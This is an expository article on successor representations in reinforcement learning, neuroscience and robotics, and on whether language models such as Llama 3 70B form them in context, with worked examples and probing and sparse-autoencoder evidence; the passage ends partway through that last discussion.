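# Do Sequence Models Trained on Many Tasks Learn Successor Representations Without Being Taught Them?

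## What a successor representation encodes

A successor representation describes a situation by what tends to come after it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from trial, error and reward which actions to take. For someone standing in the hallway of a house, the representation is a list of numbers, one for each room. Each number measures how often the person is expected to be in that room from now on, with early visits counting for more than late ones. Two spots on either side of a wall are close together on a floor plan, but their lists differ a good deal if the way round is long.

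*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation to help learning agents generalise. What an agent has learned about one state should carry over to another to the extent that the same states follow both. Engineers have since used the representation to build agents that adapt quickly when their goals change, and neuroscientists have used it to model the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation. More recently, researchers studying transformers and recurrent networks (neural networks that read a sequence and predict what comes next) have found internal structure that looks similar, in networks that nobody trained to have it. They disagree about whether the similarity is real, and readers need an exact definition of the representation to follow the disagreement.

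### States, rewards and expected visits

Reinforcement learning divides the world into states and time into steps. At every step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the environment then moves it to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it picks its actions. Each state carries a reward R(s), a number that may be zero or negative. The agent's aim is a large total over the long run, and by convention a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the total that the agent can expect from there on:

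V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that a trajectory continues after each step. The discount γᵗ on a visit t steps ahead is then the probability that the trajectory lasts that long. With γ = 0.9, a trajectory visits ten states on average, including the starting state. The discount factor therefore sets a soft horizon, which gets longer as γ approaches 1.

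Now fix a policy. Averaging over the actions it picks leaves a single table of one-step probabilities, the transition matrix P, whose entry P(s, s′) is the chance of going from s to s′ in one step. The successor representation is a second table of the same shape. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy:

M(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ·1(s₁ = s′) + γ²·1(s₂ = s′) + … | s₀ = s ]

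Here 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each row of M lists where the agent will go from one starting state, and each column lists how strongly each starting state leads to one destination.

M follows from P by a short derivation. The expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is just the probability that it is 1, so each term in the definition is the probability of being in s′ after t steps, times γᵗ. To get the two-step probabilities one multiplies P by itself, since going from s to s′ in two steps means going to some state k and then from k to s′, and the matrix product adds up these routes over every k. In the same way Pᵗ holds the t-step probabilities. Adding the terms gives

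M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the visit that the agent is already making at the start. Every term after I contains a factor γP. Pulling it out leaves the original series inside the brackets, so M = I + γPM. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The inverse exists because γ is below 1 and no row of P sums to more than 1, so the terms of the series shrink geometrically. If the process never ends, each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ), or ten discounted visits when γ = 0.9. Temporal difference learning uses the intermediate equation M = I + γPM to learn M step by step from experience.

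A successor representation is useful because it separates the effect of the policy and the environment's dynamics on value from the effect of reward. The value of a state is the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state multiplied by the discounted number of visits to it. In matrix form this is V = MR, where M describes how the world moves between states under the policy and R gives the reward in each state.

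Papers differ on when to start counting visits. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review spanning machine learning, neuroscience and psychology, counts them from the next step on, so its matrix is P(I − γP)⁻¹. Multiplying it by γ and adding I gives the M defined above. The choice changes the diagonal entries and rescales the rest, so it is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.

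A table with a row and a column for every state is hopeless for a robot with a camera, whose states are images. In such cases researchers describe each state by a list of features φ(s) and predict the discounted sum of future features instead:

ψ(s) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

These are successor features. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that they strictly generalise M. If the features only mark which state the agent is in, ψ(s) is row s of M. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a state is the same weighted sum of its successor features, so predictions of future features stay separate from the reward weights.

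### A chain of three states

Take three states, A, B and C. The agent always moves from A to B and from B to C, and the episode ends after C. P then has two non-zero entries, A to B and B to C. P² has one, A to C. P³ is zero everywhere, so the series stops after three terms. With γ = 0.9 it gives:

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
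| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If C has a reward of 10 and the other states have none, multiplying each row by the rewards gives a value of 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. If the reward at C is then removed and a reward of 5 is placed at B, the rows stay the same, and the same multiplication gives 4.5, 5 and 0. An agent that is told the new rewards can calculate these values without taking any steps.

By contrast, an agent that stores only the three values needs three walks to adjust to the change. Each time it leaves a state, it replaces that state's value with the reward there plus 0.9 times the stored value of the next state. Its values for A, B and C start at 8.1, 9 and 10. On the first walk after the change, A stays at 8.1 because B still has its old value of 9. B then becomes 14, the new reward of 5 plus 0.9 times the old value of 10 at C, and C becomes 0. On the second walk, A rises to 12.6,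 even further from its correct value of 4.5, and B settles at 5. A reaches 4.5 only on the third walk. The delay is small with three states, but in a large maze the effect of a moved reward has to spread back along every corridor in this way.

### How the stored table misleads

M describes the world under one policy, but a new goal usually requires a new policy. Suppose the agent at A has a second action that leads to a new state D, where the episode ends, but its policy has always been to go to B. M(A, D) is then 0. If the reward is 10 at D and 0 everywhere else, V = MR gives A a value of 0, although A would be worth 9 if the agent went to D. An agent at A can still find the reward by comparing its two neighbours, since D's own row gives D a value of 10. An agent one step before A cannot, because the value it has for A is 0. If the old policy had chosen between B and D by tossing a fair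 coin, M(A, D) would be 0.45 and A's value would be 4.5, which is too low but would still lead the agent towards A.

Carvalho and colleagues give example entries of M for a small grid. Under random movement, the entry for a cell near the agent is 5.97, and the entry for a more distant cell on the way to the goal is 0.16. Under the best policy for reaching the goal in the same grid, the entry for that distant cell rises to 0.66, and the entries for cells off the path drop to exactly 0. They add that after the reward changes, values computed from the old policy's M are not strictly correct but are typically a good first guess.

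M also depends on how an agent explores before there is any reward. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, let simulated agents explore a grid or a maze for 50 unrewarded trials and then introduced a reward. Agents whose exploration had aligned with the future goal learned the rewarded task faster than agents that had explored at random, explored towards the wrong place or not explored. Rats showed a similar pattern in older maze experiments. Each style of exploration produced a different M, and some suited the later task better than others.

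A change in the transitions causes a different problem. In the plain chain with a reward of 10 at C, suppose the link from B to C is cut, so that the episode now ends at B. If the agent discovers this while at B, it can correct B's row to (0, 1, 0), and the value of B falls from 9 to 0. A's row is still (1, 0.9, 0.81), so A keeps its value of 8.1, even though the agent can no longer reach the reward from A either. A's row stays wrong until the agent walks from A through B again. The error arises because a changed entry of P appears in every product in the series that includes that transition, so a local change in the world alters entries of M for distant states.

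Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both situations in grid versions of mazes that the psychologist Edward Tolman had used with rats. In one, the agent explored at random, then learned where a reward was by being placed there repeatedly, never by walking to it. On its first test, it took the shortest path from the start. In the other, the agent knew a route to a reward, then learned from experience right beside a barrier that the route was blocked. Back at the start, it headed for the barrier instead of taking the detour. They report that no setting of the model's parameters corrected this failure.

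The detour failure comes from storing M. An agent that stores P and recomputes (I − γP)⁻¹ before each decision avoids this failure. Russek and colleagues propose this algorithm and another that updates M between decisions by replaying old experience. The recomputing agent still estimates P from its own past choices, so the M it computes still reflects its old policy.

### What revaluation tests are for

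These strengths and failures suggest a way to tell from behaviour alone what kind of prediction a learner relies on. In a revaluation test, the learner first learns an environment. The experimenter then changes either the rewards or the transitions, but not both, and checks the learner's choices at a point it has not revisited since the change.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences again, starting from the second stimulus. In the reward condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the transition condition, the third stimuli were swapped, and each kept its original reward. Participants then chose between the first stimuli of the two sequences.

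The first sequence is A₁, B₁, C₁, with a reward of 10 at the end, and the second is A₂, B₂, C₂, with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, A₁ is initially worth 8.1 and A₂ is worth 0.81, so A₁ is the better choice. A₂ becomes the better choice if the rewards are swapped, or if the transitions are swapped so that B₁ leads to C₂ and B₂ leads to C₁. An agent with a stored M adapts to the reward swap easily. Row A₁ still correctly predicts C₁, and C₁ is now worth 1, so the values of A₁ and A₂ swap. After the transition swap, the agent values B₁ and B₂ correctly because it has just seen where they lead. But row A₁ still predicts C₁, which is still worth 10, so the agent keeps choosing A₁.

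Model-free and model-based methods differ from the successor representation in what they store. Model-free methods store values, or preferences among actions, without the transitions and rewards they depend on. Model-based methods store the one-step transitions and the rewards, and compute values from them when choosing an action.

| Method | What it stores | Choice after rewards change | Choice after transitions change |
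|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Values | Wrong | Wrong |
| Successor representation | M and the rewards | Right | Wrong |
| Model-based | One-step transitions and the rewards | Right | Right |

The combination of adapting to new rewards and failing after transitions change points to a stored M. Neither result is enough alone, because a learner that adapts to new rewards might instead have a full model of the environment, and one that fails after transitions change might have only values. Replay makes the learners in the table even harder to tell apart, because an agent that replays old experience between the change and the test can correct its M and pass every test. The prediction "right after rewards change" holds only where the old policy still visits the places that now matter, as the fork at A showed.

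People tend to behave like the middle row of the table. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this logic to test human learners in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their study as showing that people have trouble revising their choices after changes in transitions or policy, which is milder than the complete failure in the table. Rats also seem to manage at least some detours, which is why Russek and colleagues doubt that a stored M alone could account for everything animals do.

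The middle row also involves a trade-off in computation. Value iteration, a standard model-based procedure, sweeps repeatedly over all states, and each sweep takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Once M is known, computing a state's value only requires multiplying one row of M by the rewards, which takes about as little computation as a model-free look-up. However, M must store as many entries as the square of the number of states, and it has the rigidity described above.

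An exact M with a known γ determines the one-step transition probabilities under the policy, though it does not separate the effects of individual actions. Lehnert and Littman point out that M is invertible, and rearranging M⁻¹ = I − γP gives P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. Carvalho and colleagues write that M discards information about individual transitions, which is right in the sense that an agent cannot look up or correct those probabilities one at a time in M. This matters when searching for M inside a neural network, because a network that holds P and one that holds M may have the same information but differ in which predictions they have already computed.

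### Smooth patterns, and a map in the brain

Much of the evidence about neural networks concerns the eigenvectors of M more than its individual entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern of numbers, here one per state, that the matrix simply multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. If Pv = λv, each further power of P multiplies v by λ again, so M multiplies v by 1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.9, that factor is 10 when λ is 1, about 5.3 when λ is 0.9, 1 when λ is 0 and about 0.53 when λ is −1. The leading eigenvectors of M are therefore the ones whose λ is close to 1. P replaces each state's number with the average over the states one step away, so when λ is close to 1, every state's number nearly equals the average of its neighbours' and the pattern is smooth over the graph of states. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) measures roughness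 as the square root of half the sum of squared differences between pairs of states, each weighted by the probability of moving between them. For an eigenvector of length 1 and a symmetric P, the quantity under the root is exactly 1 − λ. Machado and colleagues show that in a floor plan of four connected rooms, the smoothest pattern that is not constant runs from one corner of the building to the diagonally opposite corner. The argument requires movement that can go both ways along each link, so Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman assume a random walk in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. It yields nothing on the one-way chain from A to C, where P's only eigenvalue is 0. Changing γ changes the weights of the patterns but not the patterns themselves. P has the same eigenvectors as M, and so does the graph Laplacian, which is I − P in its simplest form and gives the smooth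 patterns the smallest eigenvalues. M therefore predicts a smooth picture of the graph, as do several simpler matrices.

The best-known claim that a successor representation arises without being engineered concerns the brain. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that each place cell stands for a possible future location and fires in proportion to the discounted number of visits the animal can expect to make there. The activity of all the cells at one moment is then a row of M, and the map of where a single cell fires is a column. On a track that a rat always runs in one direction, the column for a location stretches back along the approach to it, and recorded place fields also skew backwards. Columns of M also stop at walls, as place fields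 tend to. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across a room and sit in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, would correspond to the eigenvectors of M. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some predictions don't match the recordings. Their model predicts larger place fields near a reward, but recordings from a ring-shaped water maze found fields of about the usual size. In rectangular rooms, the model's eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, while the spacing of real grid cells is roughly the same in all directions. Others have since placed the representation elsewhere in the circuit. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, for example, models the subiculum, a region next to the hippocampus, as a successor representation built on top of place cells. The evidence is mostly a resemblance between simulated and recorded firing, and much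 of the argument about artificial networks depends on how much such a resemblance can establish.

### Looking for M inside a sequence model

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other parts process each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A recurrent network makes similar predictions from a single vector, which it updates after each element of the sequence. Training,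 in its basic form, adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

In in-context learning, a large model's predictions improve as it processes more of an input, even though its weights stay fixed after training. For example, a model given a long list of words produced by a random walk on a graph absent from its training data may come to predict which words can follow which. If a successor representation arises this way, it forms in the residual stream while the model processes a single prompt.

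Researchers often use a linear probe to look for a successor representation. They know the graph, so they can compute its successor matrix M. They record the residual stream at each token, fit a linear map from the recorded vectors to the rows of M, and check the fit on held-out examples. A good fit shows that the network's activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers ablate part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and check whether the network's predictions get worse.

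One reason to expect no successor representation is that predicting the next state doesn't require one. For a network reading a random walk, the best possible prediction after state s is row s of P. The training objective has no term for visits five or ten steps later, which M includes.

Training on many tasks gives a reason to expect a successor representation even when a model isn't taught one. Suppose an agent has to estimate values in a single maze, under one fixed policy, for a reward function that changes from task to task. When the reward is 1 at s′ and 0 elsewhere, the correct values are the column of M for s′. An agent that gets the values right for every such reward has in effect computed all of M, even though it was never trained to predict expected visits. The argument is weaker for a capable agent, which changes its policy along with the reward and might search for a route each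 time instead of storing M. Still, it is reasonable to test whether M emerges, and the argument suggests that a wider range of tasks might produce more of it.

Whether a successor representation counts as emergent depends on the training signal. A network is taught the representation when its training includes a loss on predictions of future state occupancy or future features. If a network trains only on next tokens, rewards or labels for the correct action, anything resembling M is emergent, because it is a by-product of training for another objective.

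Researchers have given five different answers to whether sequence models trained on many tasks learn successor representations. Some hold that language models learn them in context, from the sequence in the prompt. Others think the same graph-like geometry comes from attention heads that copy tokens seen next to earlier occurrences of the current one, in which case long-run prediction would not be needed to explain it. Researchers who study agents trained across many mazes have found evidence of an internal map whose form suits the task and need not be a table of future visits. Others argue on more theoretical grounds that a next-token predictor stores the state that determines the future, without summing over that future. Researchers who build long-range prediction into their training objectives maintain that models have to be trained specifically to learn such structure, because next-step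 prediction does not reliably produce it.

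## How reinforcement learning systems learn successor representations on purpose

An agent can learn M before it has found any reward, because every step it takes is evidence about where states lead. The usual method is temporal difference (TD) learning, which corrects a long-run prediction towards what the agent has just observed plus the discounted prediction from the next state. In the form that Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) give in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, an agent that moves from s to s′ changes row s of its table as follows:

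M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + η [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the row for s moves. The bracketed term is the TD error, which is 1ₛ plus γ times the next state's row, minus the current state's row. The rule follows from M = I + γPM. The agent doesn't know P, so it replaces the average over possible next states' rows with the row of the state it reached.

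### Three walks along the chain

In the same chain from A to B to C, with γ = 0.9, the table starts at zero and η = 1, so each update sets a row equal to its target. On the first walk, B's row is still all zeros when the agent leaves A, so A's row becomes (1, 0, 0). Likewise, B's row becomes (0, 1, 0) and C's becomes (0, 0, 1). On the second walk, A's row becomes (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0.9, 0). A's row doesn't include the visit to C until the third walk.

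| After walk | Row A | Row B | Row C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0.9, 0) | (0, 1, 0.9) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0.9, 0.81) | (0, 1, 0.9) | (0, 0, 1) |

When transitions are random, η has to be smaller so that one unusual step doesn't overwrite a row, but a smaller η also slows learning. With η = 0.5, M(A, C) is only about 0.10 after three walks. Researchers call this method bootstrapping because each prediction builds on another. It carries information back one link per walk.

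The agent that stored only values had the same delay, because TD on M amounts to ordinary value learning for every possible single-state goal at once. Blier and colleagues prove that, when M is stored in a table and rewards are deterministic, learning M by TD and then computing MR gives exactly the values that TD would learn directly. Learning M has an advantage when the rewards change, or when a neural network replaces the table and can generalise between goals.

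An eligibility trace speeds this up. The agent keeps a trace for each state, a number that goes up by 1 on a visit and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. It applies each new error to all the rows, in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0, this is the rule above. With λ = 1, A's trace is still 0.9 when the agent records B and 0.81 when it records C, so A's row reaches (1, 0.9, 0.81) on the first walk. With λ = 0.5, the first walk gives (1, 0.45, 0.2025), and later walks fill in the rest. Long traces make learning noisier, because each trace reflects one particular trajectory.

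The agent can also count transitions, estimate P from the counts and compute (I − γP)⁻¹. One walk is again enough for the chain. Unlike TD, this method leaves no stale rows once the estimate of P reflects a blocked corridor. Inverting a large matrix after every step takes a lot of computation, but Blier and colleagues derive an update that gives the same M without storing P. When the agent moves from s to s′, the update uses that transition to connect every known path into s with every known path out of s′. In expectation, it behaves like Newton's method for inverting a matrix. At full learning rate, one Newton step extends an M that covers paths of up to k steps to paths of up to 2k + 1 steps, while TD adds a single step. However, the method updates every entry of M each time, and learning became unstable when they updated only a sample of entries.

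### Which rule people use

These rules converge to the same M under suitable conditions, so telling them apart requires observing learning as it happens. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) did this in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, using data from an earlier experiment. Participants saw sequences of 1,500 cues and pressed the matching keys as fast as they could. Unknown to them, each sequence was a random walk on a graph. The graph was usually a lattice, a random graph, or one with 15 nodes in three clusters. People respond faster to cues they expect, so reaction times are a rough measure of their predictions.

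A model that learned M fitted the reaction times better than one that learned only one-step transition probabilities. A simpler model, which tracked how often each cue had appeared recently but ignored what preceded it, fitted better than both. The best fit combined this recency model with a learned M, so long-run predictions explain part of the effect that recency doesn't, but they explain less of it than recency does.

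In the combined model, the estimates of λ were 0.75 for the clustered graph, 0.64 for the lattice and 0.79 for the random graphs. These values suggest that people learned mainly through eligibility traces, although most earlier work had assumed bootstrapping alone. Kahn and colleagues also tested for each mechanism directly. If someone sees S, X, T and then S again, a trace will already have strengthened the expectation that T follows S. People responded about 30 milliseconds faster when T came next than they did in matched sequences without the first S. The corresponding test for bootstrapping found no significant effect, but it had about 15,000 observations, compared with 94,000 for the trace test, and couldn't rule out an effect of similar size. Estimating P and inverting it explained nothing in the reaction times beyond what the other models explained.

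The task gave people no obvious reason to learn M, since the next cue depended only on the current one. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the brain may learn predictions suited to more general settings, or may blur its one-step predictions with longer-range ones. The strength of the recency model is also a reason for caution about M-like patterns in networks, because a much simpler statistic of the recent past can explain much of the same data.

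### Reward weights and a library of policies

In large state spaces, engineers train a neural network to predict successor features instead of M. The TD rule stays the same except that the features φ(s) replace 1ₛ. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give each task its own reward weights w, so that the reward is φ·w. The value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy is ψ(s, a)·w, where ψ(s, a) is the successor features for that action and policy. For a new task, the agent only has to find w, which it can do by fitting observed rewards. It can then immediately evaluate every old policy on the new task.

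They combine this with generalised policy improvement. The agent stores successor features for several policies, and in each state it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. In the earlier fork example, the policy always went from A to B, so a reward at D added nothing to the value of moving towards A from one step before it. If the agent has also stored a policy that goes to D, and the reward there is 10, the move towards A has a value of 0 under the first policy and 8.1 under the second, so the agent heads for A. The agent can follow one policy in one part of a building and another elsewhere, and may do better than it would by following either policy throughout.

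Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the combined policy is never worse than any policy in the library. A second theorem limits how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new task. This limit grows with the distance between the new task's w and the nearest w among the tasks the agent has already solved. The distance is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9, so the guarantee is loose unless the tasks are close.

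In the main experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal, collecting or avoiding three classes of object along the way. The rewards for these classes changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent earned more than double the average return of a method that reused old policies without them. That method had itself earned roughly double the return of Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already built in the information the agent needed about the test tasks.

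### One representation for every reward

To avoid choosing features in advance, one can learn M itself for continuous states. The chance of reaching any exact point is then usually zero, so the table gives way to a successor measure, which assigns to each region the expected discounted time spent there. Blier and colleagues represent it by a density m(s, x), which measures how much more or less of its discounted future the agent spends near x than the training data would suggest. They train m to minimise the squared gap between the current prediction and its TD target. Leaving out terms that don't affect the gradient, the loss is

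L = E[ (m(s, x) − γm̄(s′, x))² ] − 2E[ m(s, s) ]

where s → s′ is an observed transition, x is an unrelated state drawn from the data, and m̄ is a copy of the network that stays fixed during the update. The first term makes the prediction from s agree with the discounted prediction from s′. A network that output zero everywhere would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term pushes up the density at the state where the agent actually is. A simpler method would pick a random goal and reward the agent for hitting it, but in a continuous space that never happens. The second term gets round this by treating the state the agent has just visited as a goal it has reached.

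Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, extend the method from one policy to a family of policies indexed by a vector z. They write the density as the dot product of two learned vectors, F(s, a, z)·B(x). The forward representation F summarises the future after taking action a in state s under policy z, and the backward representation B summarises how an agent reaches x. They train F and B with the same loss, replacing m with F·B.

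For any reward r, the agent computes z_r, the average of r(x)B(x) over the data. The value of action a in state s under any policy z in the family is then F(s, a, z)·z_r. Policy z is defined to pick the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z, so policy z_r always picks the action with the highest value under that same policy. Such a policy is optimal. An agent with exact F and B therefore needs no planning or further training when it receives a new reward.

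*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that exact vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values. Training is also circular, because F and the policies depend on each other, and the standard convergence proof fails. The paper's alternative method learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, then improves on that policy once for each reward. This brings back the weakness seen at the fork, but the method still scored 24% higher on average than the original on new tasks across ten simulated control domains.

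*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the circularity in another way. It proves that every policy's successor measure in an environment is a fixed offset plus a combination of the same basis functions. The agent learns the basis once and then searches for the combination that suits a new reward.

Forward-backward training now works on a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller in simulation that lets the real robot follow a recorded motion, reach a pose or pursue a reward function without retraining. Average return on reward tasks was lower under more realistic conditions, falling from 299 for a version with full access to the simulator's state and undisturbed physics to 222 for the deployable version under randomised physics.

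Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera in *P-BFM* so that the same robot could handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. Their backward representation covers only the robot's body, while the forward representation and the policy also include the terrain. A command such as "walk forward" therefore has the same z on every terrain, and the policy adapts the steps. They tested it on 994 unseen motions over seven kinds of terrain. In the table, recovery means returning to roughly the right heading and speed within five seconds of a disturbance and then maintaining them.

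| Controller | Joint error (radians) | Heading error | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-BFM | 0.13 | 6.7° | 61.4% |
| P-BFM without heading instructions | 0.13 | 14.6° | 39.5% |
| P-BFM without velocity instructions | 0.13 | 6.3° | 42.9% |
| UFO (forward-backward, no camera) | 0.16 | 28.9° | 16.6% |
| PMT (imitates motions adapted to terrain) | 0.46 | 84.4° | 0.5% |

On the physical robot, the controller climbed stairs, performed cartwheels on and around a platform, and stepped over a block when someone kicked the robot off balance. The successor measure accounts for only part of this. UFO has no camera, and the table shows how much P-BFM relies on explicit heading and velocity instructions, which have their own hand-designed training signals. Other training signals reward natural-looking movement and physical regularity.

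The inputs also limit which tasks such a robot can represent. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes that the backward representation in BFM-Zero's G1 controller takes in only the robot's own joints and body. A reward for opening a door or moving a cube is not a function of those inputs, so no z can express it.

### A recurrent network that settles on M

A network can also produce M without storing it. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, study a recurrent network with one neuron per state. Its input φ, which here means a pattern of activity and not a list of features, is 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. At each moment, the network passes its activity x through its connections J, scales the result by γ and adds the input again. The activity stops changing when

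x = γJx + φ, which rearranges to x = (I − γJ)⁻¹φ

If the connection from one neuron to another equals the probability of moving from the first neuron's state to the second's, x is the current state's row of M. (J is P with its rows and columns swapped, because neuroscientists list the receiving neuron first.) For the chain with input A, the activity starts at (1, 0, 0), becomes (1, 0.9, 0) after one pass and settles at (1, 0.9, 0.81) after two. TD needed three walks to learn this row, but the network computes it while processing a single input, without changing its connections. Lowering γ to 0.5 gives (1, 0.5, 0.25) with no new learning, so adjusting γ is enough to change how far ahead the network predicts.

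A network that has learned the one-step transition matrix P therefore needs little more than a feedback loop to compute the successor representation M. This makes it more plausible that a sequence model would learn M, since predicting the next state of a random walk already requires P. But next-state prediction does not directly encourage a network to learn the feedback, and a transformer has no loop within a single token's computation. It would have to apply P repeatedly across its layers, so the number of layers limits how many times it can do so.

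Fang and colleagues derived a learning rule that strengthens a connection when the sending neuron was active just before the receiving one, then subtracts the input that existing connections supply. The subtraction turns raw counts into probabilities. Each connection changes using only information available at the receiving neuron, which makes the rule plausible for a brain. In simulations on a circular track, it estimated M faster than TD did. The rule works only while the network's activity stays stable, and stability is harder to maintain as γ rises. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, used the network to guide simulated agents through small mazes. In an open grid, its output sped up learning mainly when it was fed to the part of the agent that chose actions, and had less effect when fed to the part that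 estimated values.

Small changes to the learning rule change the M that the network learns. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, tested a version that strengthens connections equally whichever neuron is active first. The network then learned the M of a walk that averages forward and backward movement. On a circular track, its M was the same whether the agent mostly went clockwise or anticlockwise. Simulated agents with this M found new targets more easily in spaces where they could retrace their steps, and less easily where they couldn't.

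In all these artificial systems, a designer chose what the system would learn. TD learning and forward-backward training include future visits directly in the training target, as do the successor-type losses that *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds to imitation learners. Successor features use future features in the target instead. The recurrent network has no such target, but Fang and colleagues chose both the rule that makes its connections match P and the feedback that turns P into M.

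## The case that language models learn successor representations in context

Training on text corrects only a language model's prediction of the next token. Even so, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* that a large model uses TD errors to build something close to M while it processes a prompt. They mainly studied Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, which they call blocks. Their most direct test uses a random walk with no rewards, and two other tasks include rewards. Separate theoretical work shows that a transformer can carry out TD learning without changing its weights.

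### Sparse autoencoders

Llama's residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token, and a single number rarely stands for a single thing. Networks tend to spread each concept over many numbers and to use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns a residual vector h into a list z of non-negative numbers called latents, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Training minimises

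‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁²

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents and β sets the strength of the penalty on them. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second pushes latents towards zero, so the autoencoder has to account for each vector with only a few of them. Ideally, each latent then tracks one recognisable quantity. Researchers can correlate a latent with a quantity they care about, such as a TD error. They can also set it to zero, decode the result and put the altered vector back into the model to see what changes.

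Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every block and every task. In the graph task, each autoencoder had 8,192 latents, but only a few dozen were active.

### A random walk over three communities

The graph has 15 nodes in three communities of five, and every node has four neighbours. Two nodes in each community are bottlenecks, which have one of their four neighbours in another community. The researchers named the nodes with everyday words such as "cake" and "horse", and reassigned the names in each of 20 runs. The prompt asked for the next object in a sequence and then listed 401 observations from a random walk on the graph. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the comma after each word. Because the token was always a comma, it couldn't cause differences between the recorded vectors.

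After about 100 transitions, Llama predicted the next word almost as well as possible, averaging 24.3% accuracy against a ceiling of 25%. No predictor can do better than 25% on average, because the walk moves to each of the four neighbours with equal probability. Llama's accuracy is weak evidence of how it represents the graph, since a predictor that repeated whatever followed the current word last time would also score 25% once it had seen every node. Attention heads that form induction circuits do roughly this. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a similar task that such copying runs in parallel with inference about the graph.

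The evidence for M therefore has to come from inside the model. Demircan and colleagues took the vector from Llama's last encounter with each node and drew a two-dimensional map of the distances between these vectors. From block to block, the map looked more like the one they drew from M, with the communities as separate clusters. From about block 20 onwards, a linear classifier could also distinguish bottlenecks from other nodes, and it did best about halfway through the model. They tested the classifier on a run it hadn't been trained on, where the words had new positions in the graph, so it couldn't rely on the words themselves.

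They point out that predicting the next word doesn't require representing bottlenecks. That makes the finding interesting, but the result doesn't distinguish M from P. A bottleneck's row of P has a nonzero entry for a state in another community, so a network that stored only one-step transitions would also contain the information needed to identify bottlenecks.

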